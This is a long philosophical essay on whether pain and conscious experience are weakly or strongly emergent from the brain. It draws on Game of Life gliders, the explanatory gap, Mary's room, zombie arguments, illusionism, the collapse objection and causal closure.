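- powers(Q) = {make her reach for a glass, make her ask for water, cause reading 2 on an electrode, use oxygen at rate 2}
- powers(thirst) = {make her reach for a glass, make her ask for water}

Thirst lacks two of P's powers, so it is not identical to P. But it is nothing over and above P, because P already has every power that thirst has. Wilson adds that thirst matches the effect better than the firing does, because the cook would still have reached for the glass if her thirst had had a different physical basis. The exclusion argument is about whether thirst, on this account, causes anything in its own right.

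The glider meets Wilson's conditions. Each of the four arrangements of a glider heading down and to the right has the power to put the same shape one cell further along after four steps. Each also has the power to switch on a different set of cells at the next step. Being a glider with that heading has only the shared power. Settling into the R-pentomino's final debris is also a shared feature. Three other five-cell patterns listed on LifeWiki turn into the R-pentomino after two steps, so they end in the same remains at step 1105, although their immediate effects differ. For Wilson it makes no difference that we can work out the glider's future without simulating every step but apparently can't do so for the R-pentomino.

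Critics have found cases in which having fewer powers does not seem to be enough for emergence. If a particle has a certain mass and a certain charge, its mass has only some of the powers of the two together, but nobody thinks that the mass is a higher-level feature of the particle. Shoemaker simply excludes such cases. Wilson can answer them by comparing red and scarlet. The mass is one of a pair of features, whereas scarlet is not redness plus some second feature, so a determinable is never part of its determinate in the way that the mass is part of the pair. The two accounts work better together than either does alone.

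Andrew Melnyk raises a deeper problem. If a feature has an inner nature beyond its powers, then P might have all of S's powers without supplying S's nature. Wilson replies that such hidden natures would make no difference to anything scientists study, so they have no bearing on whether S is physically acceptable. This reply is convincing for thirst, if thirst is only what makes people look for a drink.

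### Are the patterns only descriptions?

The simplest objection to weak emergence is that it violates parsimony, the principle that a theory should not include more things than it needs. If the cells and the rules fix everything that happens on the grid, there seems to be no reason to add gliders to the list of what exists. "Glider" could just be a convenient word for certain arrangements of living cells. John Heil suggests something similar about "red", which in his view picks out lower-level features that resemble each other imperfectly, rather than naming a higher-level feature. These critics can grant that people need such words, since nobody could follow a brain particle by particle. But they regard this as a fact about people's limitations, not as evidence about what exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strong emergentists raise the same objection because they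 think a higher-level feature needs more independence than physicalism allows.

Bedau answers by comparing two streams of gliders. In the first, an untidy patch of living cells happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders along one diagonal, and the only explanation is the history of the individual cells. In the second, the six gliders come from a glider gun, a pattern that fires a new glider every 46 steps. Someone could again give the history of every cell, but it would leave out the fact that the pattern is a gun. Because it is a gun, a seventh glider will follow, and a different gun of the same type would have produced the same stream. Bedau concedes that the critics are right about the accidental stream, where talk of emergence reflects only the difficulty of following the cells. He thinks the gun is an objective large-scale structure because what it would do in other circumstances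 doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.

A critic can reply that the rules for the cells also fix what each possible gun would do, so somebody with enough time could work all of this out without using the word "gun". Wilson admits that she has not ruled out this view, but she argues that the burden of proof is on the critics, because the sciences appear to describe higher-level features and the critics have given no good reason to discount that appearance. She also points out that the resemblances Heil relies on may themselves be higher-level features.

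Parsimony is a stronger reason to avoid new basic things or laws than to avoid things that the existing basic ones already fix. Weakly emergent features are already fixed in this way, so denying them makes a theory little simpler. Affirming them doesn't add much either, at least in the Game of Life, where people who accept gliders and people who deny them agree about every cell at every step. Someone can say that there are only cells and no gliders without losing anything she cared about, but few people would accept that there is only neural firing and no hurt, and that "hurt" is a convenient way of talking about the firing. Non-reductive physicalists therefore need higher-level features such as pain to be real, and not just useful to mention.

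They hope that the cook's experience stands to her brain as the glider stands to the cells. Her pain would then be a real feature of her, and psychologists could discover laws about it without knowing which neurons were firing, just as a player can predict a glider without tracking its cells. An animal with a very different nervous system could feel the same pain. Her pain would require no soul or special law linking brains with feelings, because the physical facts about her would be enough to make her hand hurt, as the starting cells and the rules are enough to make the glider move. This depends on whether pain, like the glider's movement, is entirely a matter of what the parts do together.

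## Why weak emergence may not be enough for experience

Anyone who knows the starting cells and the two rules of the Game of Life can work out that a glider will move, without any extra rule about gliders. They can't coherently imagine the same cells and rules producing a glider that stays still. The cook's pain seems different. A physiologist with the complete physical record of her brain and all the laws of physics could work out that her hand would jerk back and that she would say "that hurts". It is not clear that he could work out that it did hurt, and he seems able to imagine all of these events happening without any pain.

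Broad made a similar point with his archangel. Since the 1980s, Joseph Levine, Frank Jackson and David Chalmers have developed it into three arguments, each starting from a gap in what people can explain, know or rule out by reasoning. Jackson and Chalmers inferred from such gaps that the physical facts do not determine how pain feels. Levine thought this inference went too far.

### The explanatory gap

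Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compares the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are the slow nerve fibres that carry signals from the cook's burn, and philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever physical state pain turns out to be.

Kripke argued that identities such as "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres" are necessary if true, although both seem as if they could have been false. He could explain why the heat identity seems that way. Someone who thinks she is imagining heat without moving molecules is imagining something else that feels hot and makes mercury expand. The same explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

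Levine drew a weaker conclusion from the same contrast. His reasoning comes to this:

1. A physical account explains something fully when it shows how physical processes do everything that belongs to our concept of that thing.
2. Our concept of pain includes how pain feels, as well as what causes it and what it causes.
3. An account of C-fibres shows how injury leads to avoidance, but nothing in it makes clear why the firing should feel like this and not some other way.
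4. The account therefore leaves something about pain unexplained.

Physics can explain heat without leaving a similar gap. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever warms the skin, expands mercury and makes some gases rise. Once physicists showed how moving molecules do these things, the only remaining question was why warmth feels as it does, which is again the problem of explaining experience.

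Functionalists define pain by its causal role, so they can deny that our concept of pain includes anything more. Levine replies with an example from Ned Block, in which the whole population of China organises itself so that the nation plays the causal role of pain. It seems possible that the nation would feel no pain. Even if pain is the state that plays this role, we can still ask why a state with that role should feel the way pain does.

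Another reply is that explanations have to stop somewhere. As far as Levine knew, nobody could derive the strength of gravity from a deeper law, and physicists did not conclude from this that their account of falling bodies left something out. But gravity acts on everything, whereas experience seems to occur only in highly organised systems. Levine thought it would be odd for an unexplained basic fact to appear first at that level. He held that materialism implies that every higher-level phenomenon has a physical mechanism that makes its occurrence intelligible, a requirement much like Horgan's. A strong emergentist can agree that materialism requires this but deny that the world meets the requirement.

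Identity theorists can repeat that nobody has to explain why a property accompanies itself. This is a good answer to why the hurt and the firing go together, but it does not help us decide which identity to accept. Levine imagines aliens who behave exactly as people in pain do, but whose hydraulic nervous systems work by opening "D-valves". Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens lack it, or it might be the state of having *either* firing C-fibres or open D-valves. No evidence seems able to decide between these two identities. If we understood why the firing hurts, we would know which of its features an alien would need to feel pain. This ignorance is as much a problem for non-reductive physicalists, who want to say that animals with very different nervous systems can share the cook's pain.

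Levine did not claim to have refuted materialism, because something that people can't explain in physical terms may still be physical. But according to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has come to doubt that physicalism can meet the demand for an explanation and has moved towards strong emergentism.

### What Mary learned

Frank Jackson's argument, from 1982, is about a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns everything physical about colour vision from a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees a red tomato. In a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Frank Jackson* reproduces, Jackson says it is "just obvious" that she will learn something. She had all the physical information, so "there is more to have than that, and Physicalism is false". The argument has four premises:

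1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical truths, including the truths about causes and functional roles that follow from them.
2. When she leaves, she learns something, namely what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns is a truth, and she could not have deduced it from what she knew before.
4. If physicalism were true, someone who knew all the physical truths could deduce every truth about experience.

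The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains why this improves on Broad's version. A physicalist can insist that the archangel would know the smell of ammonia, and the discussion stalls. If he says that Mary already knew what red looks like, he has to explain why she seems to learn this when she sees the tomato. The same argument applies to pain. Some people are born unable to feel it, and one of them might become the world's leading expert on burns. If doctors then cured her, it seems she would learn something the first time she touched a hot stove.

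Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. Suppose her colleagues try to trick her by showing her a blue banana. She could scan her own brain, see that it is in the state that blue things cause, and recognise the trick. Dennett thinks we underestimate how much someone with complete physical knowledge could do. He may be right, but the example shows only that Mary could tell *which* colour she was seeing, not that she knew in advance what blue would look like.

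David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that Mary gains something but deny that it is a fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis argues that knowing what an experience is like is the ability to remember, imagine and recognise it. Someone who has read every book on swimming and then learns to swim acquires a skill rather than a missing fact. If Mary is like the swimmer, her case does not count against physicalism.

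The ability hypothesis has trouble accounting for the fact that Mary can reason with what she has learned. Brian Loar pointed out that she can think "if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that", and it is hard to see how an ability could be the content of an if-clause. Some philosophers also doubt that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing facts. Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, thinks that almost everyone who writes about Lewis's view misreads it as excluding all factual knowledge. If he is right, Loar's point is less damaging than it looks, but Lewis's view then needs a separate account of the factual knowledge and of why Mary could not have had it in the room.

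Earl Conee and others suggest that Mary becomes acquainted with red the way a traveller becomes acquainted with a city by visiting it. Nobody disputes that she has a new experience. But if acquaintance also gives her a new kind of knowledge, critics ask whether that knowledge includes any facts, which reopens the original dispute.

A physicalist can also accept that Mary learns a truth but deny that she should have been able to deduce it. Nobody can deduce that water covers most of the planet from the single fact that H2O does, even though water is H2O. Jackson replied in 1995 that this is only because that fact is a small part of the physical facts. If we add that H2O fills the lakes, looks clear, has little taste and so on, the conclusion about water follows. So if physicalism is true, the complete physical facts should let Mary deduce what red looks like.

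A few years later Jackson became a physicalist himself. He still held that physicalism requires this deduction, but he decided that Mary could carry it out. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he compares colour experience with motion. On one theory, to move is to be at different places at different times. If that theory fits motion in our world, then somebody who knows where everything is at every moment can deduce what is moving. Likewise, he thinks that in our world somebody could in principle deduce "the redness of our reds", even if it seems otherwise. His later explanation is that an experience of red represents things as being a certain way and has no further inner quality for Mary to discover. He also came to agree with Lewis and Nemirow that what she gains is abilities.

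His change of mind does not refute the argument, but it shows how much depends on premise 4. Others still defend the argument, including Torin Alter, who thinks a version of it survives even if experiences are representations. Jackson never thought physicalists could accept a link between brain and experience that no reasoner could deduce, so when he became a physicalist he had to deny that Mary learns a new truth. Many physicalists find that harder to believe than that there are truths she could not deduce. According to *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* in The Philosophers' Magazine, philosophers have published more than a thousand papers on what Mary did or did not know.

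### Zombies

Chalmers made zombies famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). According to *Describing zombies*, his basic argument there is that a world physically identical to ours but without consciousness is logically possible, so facts about consciousness are further facts, over and above the physical ones. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, later set out the step from what is conceivable to what is possible. Let P be the complete microphysical truth about the universe, and let Q be the truth that the cook hurts. Then:

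1. P & ¬Q is conceivable.
2. If P & ¬Q is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If P & ¬Q is metaphysically possible, materialism is false.
4. So materialism is false.

Almost everyone accepts premise 3, since materialists hold that a physical copy of our world with nothing added would include the cook's pain.

Chalmers counts a situation as conceivable only if a perfect reasoner could not rule it out by thought alone. A wrong answer to a long multiplication may seem possible at a glance, but it is not conceivable in this sense because a perfect reasoner would find the error. The zombie also need not lack all experience. It would be enough to conceive of someone physically identical to the cook who, for a moment, sees a slightly different shade at the edge of her visual field.

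Some functionalists deny that zombies are conceivable because they think "in pain" means "in a state that plays a certain role". Most philosophers reject this definition. Other philosophers suspect that better physics or longer reflection will reveal a hidden contradiction in the idea of a zombie. Chalmers replies that physical theories describe only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change. We can deduce what a system does from such a description, so a contradiction could appear only if our concept of experience were a concept of something a system does, and he thinks it is not.

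Pain may be a harder case for Chalmers than colour. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) argues that two people might behave the same even if one saw red where the other saw green, but that a person who felt pleasure where others feel pain would make choices that led to an early death. The paper infers that an "affective zombie", a being that is like us but feels no pleasure or pain, is impossible. It says that Nagel agrees, although it also calls some of its own assumptions controversial. It concedes that the contrast shows only that if a state like pain is conscious, there are limits on how it can feel. That is a large concession, because the zombie cook feels nothing, rather than pleasure, when she touches the stove, and the firing in her brain moves her hand exactly as it moves the real cook's.

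*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), a physics paper, takes the opposite view. It says that we can consistently imagine a universe with the same material history in which our experiences were different or absent. But it qualifies this claim with "given what we understand about physics and consciousness at present", and a perfect reasoner would not be limited to present understanding. So premise 1 is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

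### From the conceivable to the possible

More physicalists dispute premise 2, though their argument is harder to follow. They point out that some necessary truths can't be known just by thinking. Water is H2O in every possible world, but people had to discover this, so it was conceivable that water was something else. Perhaps zombies are also conceivable but impossible.

Chalmers answers by distinguishing two ways a possible world can make a sentence true. An example is the sentence "water is not H2O", considered at a world where the clear liquid in the lakes and taps has a different composition, XYZ.

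- We can suppose that our own world turns out to be like that. In that case we should say that water is XYZ, so the sentence is true. Chalmers calls a sentence *1-possible* if some possible world makes it true in this way.
- We can take it as settled that our water is H2O, and treat the other world as a way that things might have gone. In that case the lakes there contain something that only resembles water, and the sentence is false. A sentence is *2-possible* if some possible world makes it true in this way.

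"Water is not H2O" is conceivable and 1-possible but not 2-possible, so a conceivable sentence need not be 2-possible. Every conceivable sentence may still be 1-possible, however. Chalmers thinks that all the familiar examples fit this pattern. In his view, someone who conceives of water that is not H2O, or of heat without moving molecules, is conceiving of a real possibility but describing it wrongly.

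To refute materialism he needs P & ¬Q to be 2-possible. For Q, the two readings seem to agree, for the reason that Kripke gave: a liquid can look like water without being water, but nothing can feel like pain without being pain. The readings may not agree for P. Suppose that "mass" refers to the property that *actually* makes things resist acceleration. Then a world in which some other property does this has something like mass, but not mass itself. A zombie world might be of this sort, with particles that behave like ours but have a different inner nature. Chalmers therefore revises the argument:

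1. P & ¬Q is conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is 1-possible, so P & ¬Q is 1-possible.
3. This leaves two options. Either P & ¬Q is 2-possible too, or a view called Russellian monism is correct.
4. The first option would refute materialism.
5. A materialist must therefore accept Russellian monism.

Russellian monism is the view that physicists describe what mass and charge do but not what they are in themselves, and that their inner nature makes experience possible. On this view, someone who imagines a zombie imagines the particles' behaviour but unknowingly leaves out their inner nature. Chalmers thinks the view is arguably a kind of physicalism, though one that many physicalists will not want. If the inner nature of particles is itself experience, the view does not count as physicalism on Wilson's definition of the physical.

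Physicalists who accept neither option have to reject premise 2 of the revised argument. They must say that zombies are conceivable although no possible world matches the description on either reading. This position is consistent, and Levine noted that a materialist can always refuse to infer that something is possible because it seems possible. But it makes the link between neural firing and pain unlike the link between H2O and water, where a real possibility always lay behind the apparent one. Physicalists need a reason to expect this one exception.

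### One fact under two concepts

Many of them attribute this to how people think about their own experiences. When the cook remembers the burn as *this* feeling, she uses a phenomenal concept, which she has because she has had the experience. A physiologist who describes the burn in terms of nerve fibres uses a different concept. Even if both concepts refer to the same property, reasoning with the physiologist's concept will never lead to the cook's, just as Lewes thought that knowing a process from outside is not the same as knowing it from within.

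Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, lists several accounts of what makes phenomenal concepts special. Loar compares them to the ability to recognise a type of cactus on sight without knowing any botany. Others compare them to "now", since a person could know the whole history of the world and still not know what time it is. Papineau thinks that a phenomenal concept contains an example of the experience itself, much as a quotation contains the word it refers to.

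If any of these accounts is right, we should expect an explanatory gap even if the hurt is physical. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* argues that however much physical information a person has, she can always think that all of it might be true while this feeling is absent. That would explain why Mary cannot deduce what red is like and why zombies are conceivable, without the need for a non-physical property in either case.

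Chalmers calls the phenomenal concept strategy perhaps the most attractive for a physicalist, but he thinks a single "master argument" defeats every version of it. He takes whatever feature is supposed to make phenomenal concepts special and asks whether we can conceive of a zombie that lacks it.

- If we can, then the physical facts do not explain the feature, because it is conceivable that they hold without it. The explanatory gap has moved from the experience to the concept.
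- If we can't, then zombies have the feature too. But a zombie is not in our position. When Zombie Mary leaves her room, she gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and she can think "I am in this state now". She does not learn what red is like, because for her it is not like anything. So the feature cannot explain what the real Mary learns.

Some physicalists answer that Zombie Mary is in the same position as us. Katalin Balog suggests that when a zombie says "I am conscious", the word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states, so the statement is true. Chalmers asks us to imagine two zombies arguing over whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond any function. Intuitively, the one who denies it is right.

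Murillo-Lara (2023), in *Leaving the Dream Behind*, accepts that zombies cannot share our position but thinks that Chalmers is wrong about why. One possible reason is that Mary and Zombie Mary have exactly the same kind of concept, and differ only because Mary has an experience for hers to refer to. Similarly, two people may have equally good grounds for believing that there is milk in their fridge, though only one of them has any. The special feature would then have to explain only why Mary could not deduce what she learns, not why there is something for her to learn.

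This seems to be a fair reply, and if it works, physicalists can accept the gap without accepting that it reflects a gap in the world. It gives them a reason to expect that the firing would *seem* not to guarantee the hurt, whether or not it does, but it does not explain why the firing hurts. The comparison with the glider therefore fails even if physicalism is true, because a player can see why the cells and rules guarantee that the glider moves.

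### Illusionism

Levine saw one other way out, which was to deny that experience has the quality the physical account seems to omit. Frankish defends this option in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). He compares three reactions to someone who appears to move objects with his mind. We could revise physics to include psychic forces, explain the movement with a known force such as electromagnetism, or conclude that it is a trick and try to work out how it is done. Frankish recommends the third reaction to the felt quality of experience.

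Frankish accepts that the cook is in pain in the ordinary sense. She has a state that registers the injury, commands her attention, distresses her and makes her pull her hand away. But she is aware of this complicated state only in outline, and she misrepresents it as a simple, private quality that no physiologist could find. Frankish uses the psychologist Richard Gregory's model of an "impossible" triangle, which looks like a solid triangle from exactly one angle and an open structure from most others. Introspection gives us only one such angle on our own brains. On this view we are zombies in the technical sense, but Frankish denies that we therefore lack an inner life, because having one just is having states that create this illusion.

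He mainly argues that when something resists all physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the simplest hypothesis is usually that it is an illusion. We cannot rule this out, because nobody can check introspection against anything else from the inside. He adds that even opponents of physicalism tend to agree that zombies would make the same claims about their experiences as we do. If we would claim to have felt qualities whether or not we had them, the claim is poor evidence that we do.

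According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), critics object that an illusion of pain is already painful, because the impression of being in pain is itself an experience, so the illusionist has assumed what he denies. Frankish replies that the misleading representation has no felt quality of its own and is more like a false belief than a faint pain. This reply is consistent, but he still has to explain why the illusion is so vivid. Shabasson's *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness* (2021) proposes that we draw mistaken unconscious inferences about our sensory states, partly because we can't see how they work and partly because we assume we can't be wrong about them. *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine* (2025) repeats the complaint that illusionists still have to say why some neural structures produce the illusion and others do not. They do need to explain this, but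 it is a question about mechanisms, which physiologists know how to investigate.

Some people also worry that if no pain has a felt quality, there is less reason to care about anyone's pain. Frankish wrote in 2024 that this should make illusionists hesitate, because we should be cautious about ethically troubling views even though they may be true.

If illusionism is right, weak emergence is enough, because explaining what the cook's brain does would explain everything about her pain that needs explaining. But illusionists deny that experience as Nagel defined it exists, so they don't show how a physical world could contain it. Most people are surer that burns hurt in Nagel's sense than they are of any premise in Frankish's argument.

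### Will experience go the way of life?

Life once seemed as hard to explain as experience does now. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett imagines a vitalist who tells biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are only the "easy problems" of life. The vitalist says the hard problem is life itself, because he can imagine something that does all of this and is not alive. Dennett thinks the vitalist can't imagine what he says he can, and that people who believe in zombies make the same mistake. He lists what impresses him about his own consciousness, such as his delight, his sinking feelings and the way a vivid memory can move him to tears. He says these are all functions that his mind performs, and that subtracting them would leave only a strange conviction that something remains.

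Dennett also imagines a theory called cutism, on which some things are just plain cute, nobody can quite say why, and physicists should therefore add cuteness to mass and charge as a basic property. The theory is absurd, and Dennett thinks that adding experience to the list is no better without independent evidence for it.

In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers replies that Dennett had to invent his vitalist. Real vitalists, such as Driesch, asked how a merely physical thing could reproduce or repair itself, not why these activities were accompanied by life, so biologists answered their question by explaining those functions. Chalmers says that explaining the functions of pain would not explain why it hurts. Papineau puts Chalmers's point in terms of concepts. We start with an idea of the role that genes or living things play, and scientists then find what plays it,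 but we do not think of experiences only by their roles.

Chalmers also rejects the demand for independent evidence, because experience, unlike the life force, is one of the things a theory has to explain. He doubts the test of subtracting the functions as well. A colour has hue, saturation and brightness. If we take away the hue, perhaps nothing worth noticing is left, but it does not follow that a colour is only hue. Similarly, pain might be more than its functions even if it could not exist without them.

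Chalmers seems right about the history. The analogy with life cannot show that experience consists of functions, because it works only if that is already true. But the record of past mistakes, including Broad's about silver chloride, is a reason for caution. The analogy remains popular, and *The Hard Problem is a category mistake* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Figs in Winter, draws it again and connects consciousness with the vital force. Its critics will reply as Chalmers did thirty years ago, and neither side has found a new way to persuade the other.

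### If the arguments succeed

If Jackson's original argument or Chalmers's is sound, the physical facts about the cook do not determine her hurt, so it is not weakly emergent. The relations that non-reductive physicalists rely on would still apply to thirst, if thirst is only what makes people drink, but not to the hurt. The firing might have all the causal powers of pain and still not guarantee the feeling, as Melnyk suggested in his objection to Wilson. Physicalism would then be false, unless Russellian monism is true and counts as a version of it.

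Chalmers, in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, says that to find a place for consciousness in nature we must revise our conception of one or the other. Illusionists revise our conception of consciousness. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) describes a way to revise our conception of nature, which is to treat consciousness as fundamental, not derived from anything else. Chalmers himself does this by positing additional properties, and a strong emergentist does it by positing a law that gives certain organised brains a new feature.

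Neither revision requires a soul. Mary learns what an experience of red is like, but nothing about what sort of thing has the experience. The zombie world lacks pain, but the argument doesn't require it to lack any immaterial object that our world contains. Substance dualists can accept both arguments, and so can someone who thinks the cook is made entirely of ordinary matter. To conclude from these arguments that the mind is non-physical, a substance dualist would need the further premise that whatever has a non-physical property must itself be non-physical.

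## Strong emergence: new basic features and the evidence for them

Strong emergentists think the physical facts don't settle whether the cook is in pain, but they don't believe in souls. Instead, they add a law of nature that connects her pain with the firing of her nerve cells. They hold that she consists entirely of ordinary matter and would feel nothing without a working brain, but that pain is as basic a feature of the world as mass or charge, even though it occurs only in complicated organisms. Philosophers have developed strong emergence in three main ways, with different consequences for what her nerve cells do.

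### Laws, powers and parts

Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. On his account, an exact physical duplicate of the cook would feel pain, but only because our world has basic "psychophysical" laws connecting brain states with experiences. He suggests that Broad's trans-ordinal laws were a similar idea. In his view, a perfect reasoner who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else, including chemistry, biology and economics.

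However, being impossible to deduce from the physical facts is different from depending on an extra law. If physicalists are right about phenomenal concepts, nobody can deduce the feeling of pain from the firing of neurons, yet the feeling is physical and needs no extra law. Pain would then meet Chalmers's definition of strong emergence even though physicalism was true. Chalmers differs from physicalists in claiming that only a law of nature connects the feeling with the firing.

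Chalmers also distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. In a world with only emergent qualities, the cook's cells would do exactly what physicists predict, and an additional law would produce a feeling of pain that had no effects. In a world with only emergent behaviour, every basic property would be physical, but matter in certain complicated arrangements would move in ways that the laws for simpler arrangements do not predict. A world could also have both. Chalmers is confident that our world has one emergent quality, consciousness, but does not know whether it has any emergent behaviour.

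Wilson requires a new power. On her account, a feature S is strongly emergent from a physical feature P when S depends on P and has at least one power that P lacks:

powers(S) ⊄ powers(P)

In weak emergence, by contrast, S has only some of P's powers. Suppose the cook's hurt can make channels in the membranes of her motor neurons open slightly more often than the physical forces on them would. If the firing lacks that power, the hurt is strongly emergent and causal closure is false, even if the hurt lacks the firing's powers, such as the power to use up oxygen.

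In 2005, Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong similarly defined an emergent feature as one that gives its owner capacities beyond the sum of those that come directly from its microstructure. For Wilson, the hurt depends on the firing at that moment, whereas O'Connor and Wong think that the small-scale features jointly cause the hurt over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emergent properties, this causation could be chancy. Two cooks might then have physically identical brains and only one of them hurt, so the hurt would not supervene on the physical even as a matter of law.

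Other philosophers locate the novelty in the parts. Carl Gillett thinks that the parts of certain wholes have powers they would not have if they followed only the laws that hold in simpler collections. The whole gives them these powers without exerting a force on them, a relation he calls non-productive determination. Sydney Shoemaker thinks that the parts had the powers all along, but that some of these powers are "latent" and appear only when the parts combine in the right way. On either view, a sodium ion in the cook's brain might do something that no sodium ion does in a glass of salt water. This would explain unusual behaviour in her cells, but the hurt is a harder case for Gillett. He thinks that lower-level properties realise emergent ones, and the physical facts do not realise the hurt if they leave open whether she feels it.

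Many emergentists demand both dependence by law and new powers, but these demands may also conflict. Baysan argues in *Causal emergence and epiphenomenal emergence* that no feature can meet both, and that there are therefore two varieties of strong emergence, one with new powers and one without effects.

### Was the new power there all along?

The collapse objection applies to all these accounts. Elanor Taylor's *Power emergentism and the collapse problem* (2022) illustrates it with common salt. Broad thought that even complete knowledge of sodium and chlorine would not let anyone deduce that salt dissolves in water. But sodium has the property of forming a water-soluble compound when it combines with chlorine. Someone with complete knowledge of sodium would know this, and so could deduce that salt dissolves. The seemingly emergent property "collapses" into a property of the parts.

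The same reasoning applies to the cook. If a basic law makes brains like hers feel pain, then each atom in her brain has the disposition to help produce pain when arranged with the others in that way. A complete list of the atom's dispositions would include this one, so nothing new seems to appear in her brain. Similarly, if the firing guarantees the pain, and the pain moves her hand, then the firing has the power to move her hand through the pain. In *Emergent Causal Laws and Physical Laws*, Dosanjh (2020) raises the general worry that a broad enough list of physical things can account for any emergent property.

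Taylor argues that an emergentist who removes such dispositions from the list needs a reason other than wanting to save emergence. This answers the objection that including them is cheating, since nobody could discover the disposition in sodium without having come across salt.

O'Connor and Wong distinguish the atoms' joint disposition to produce a power from the power itself. They also argue that an account in terms of particles alone would often be the worse explanation, because it would need a separate odd disposition for every arrangement of particles. An emergentist could explain the same behaviour with one family of features that go with a certain kind of organisation.

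They add that cases involving chance could favour the emergentist. Suppose a certain brain state has an even chance of producing pain, and a brain in which the pain occurs behaves differently a little later from one in which it doesn't, although the two are physically alike in the meantime. An emergentist can say the pain was there throughout and made the difference. Someone who allows only physical causes would have to say the earlier state acted on the later one with nothing in between.

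Umut Baysan and Wilson gave four further replies in 2017, and Taylor objects to each:

- *Direct and indirect powers.* The firing has the power to move the cook's hand only because it is a precondition for the hurt, which has the power directly. In the same way, an early event in a causal chain produces the outcome less directly than a later one. Taylor answers that time explains the difference in a causal chain, but nothing similar explains it here, because the firing never exercises the power without the hurt.
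- *Lightweight dispositions.* To say that the atoms are disposed to produce a hurt is only to say that they are a precondition for it. Taylor replies that if the lower level can bring about the effect at all, in whatever way, the power is not new.
- *Powers relative to forces.* A magnet attracts pins because of electromagnetism and not because of gravity, so each power rests on particular basic interactions. The power of the hurt is new if it does not rest on the physical interactions alone, even if the atoms share it. Taylor doubts that we can tell powers apart well enough for this. The power to fall and the power to dive both rest on gravity, and it is unclear whether they are one power or two. She adds that the difference between physical and non-physical forces is now doing all the work.
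- *New objects.* The hurt belongs to a new thing, such as a conscious subject, that is distinct from the collection of atoms. Taylor considers this the most extravagant reply, and thinks that its defenders have designed it around the cases they already wanted to call emergent.

Taylor concludes that we should call a feature emergent when no explanation is available of why it appears whenever parts combine in a certain way. Such a feature may or may not be basic. Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem*, expects Taylor's dispute with Baysan and Wilson to end in a draw, and attacks the collapse objection itself. Sodium and chlorine form ordinary salt at normal pressure, but at very high pressures chemists have made compounds such as NaCl₃ and Na₃Cl. To deduce everything that the elements can do, a reasoner would have to know how everything combines with everything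 else under all possible conditions. Fritzman argues that this would take more information than the universe contains, which one estimate puts at 10⁹⁰ bits. He concludes that strong emergence is everywhere.

This makes strong emergence too easy to find. Broad's archangel could do any calculation. If the known laws fixed how every compound behaves, physicalists would have all they need, even if the universe lacked the capacity to calculate it. A similar worry applies to *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, by Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes. No procedure can tell for every pattern in the Game of Life whether it will settle, yet the rules still fix what each pattern does.

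The reply about forces seems the best available, even if Taylor is right that it leaves little use for the word "emergence". Suppose someone writes the law about brains that hurt as a very complicated law about particles, which makes a difference only when the particles form a brain. Chalmers points out that we still could not fully predict what happens from the laws for simpler arrangements. Meehl and Sellars's narrower sense of "physical" allows for this, because it excludes the potentialities of a lifeless universe. Adding a disposition to hurt to the description of the atom does not make that disposition physical in this sense, since no atom displayed it before there were brains. We would therefore still need a new law, and the collapse objection affects only where we record it. Galen Strawson makes a different objection, that emergence of this kind would be brute.

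### How closure became orthodox

Causal closure is the main reason for thinking that there are no such laws. Papineau argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on naturalism that people came to believe in closure because of scientific discoveries, not because philosophers decided to be naturalists. He cites the same history that ended belief in a life force. The mechanical philosophers held that only impact could move a body, and Leibniz saw that this left Descartes's non-physical mind with no way to move an arm. He proposed that mind and body run in a harmony that God established in advance, rather than concluding that the mind is physical. Newton's forces allowed mental causes again. The conservation of energy then limited them to causes that obey strict laws, and physiologists who studied nerve cells found no effect that needed a mental cause.

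A modern strong emergentist can accept all of this up to the work on nerve cells. It is a common mistake to think that conservation of energy rules out a law connecting organised brains with new effects. Let T be the kinetic energy of the particles in the cook's brain and V their potential energy from the known forces. Now add a further potential energy W, which depends only on how the particles are arranged and is zero except in certain brains. The law of conservation becomes

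T + V + W = constant

and the particles can speed up when W falls, just as a stone speeds up when it loses height. The new force obeys a strict law, as conservation requires, and emergentists already believe in such laws.

The case for closure therefore depends on nerve physiology, where researchers looked for unexplained effects and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how small an effect they could have detected and whether they looked in the right cells under the right conditions. Papineau himself writes only that the research "arguably" supports closure.

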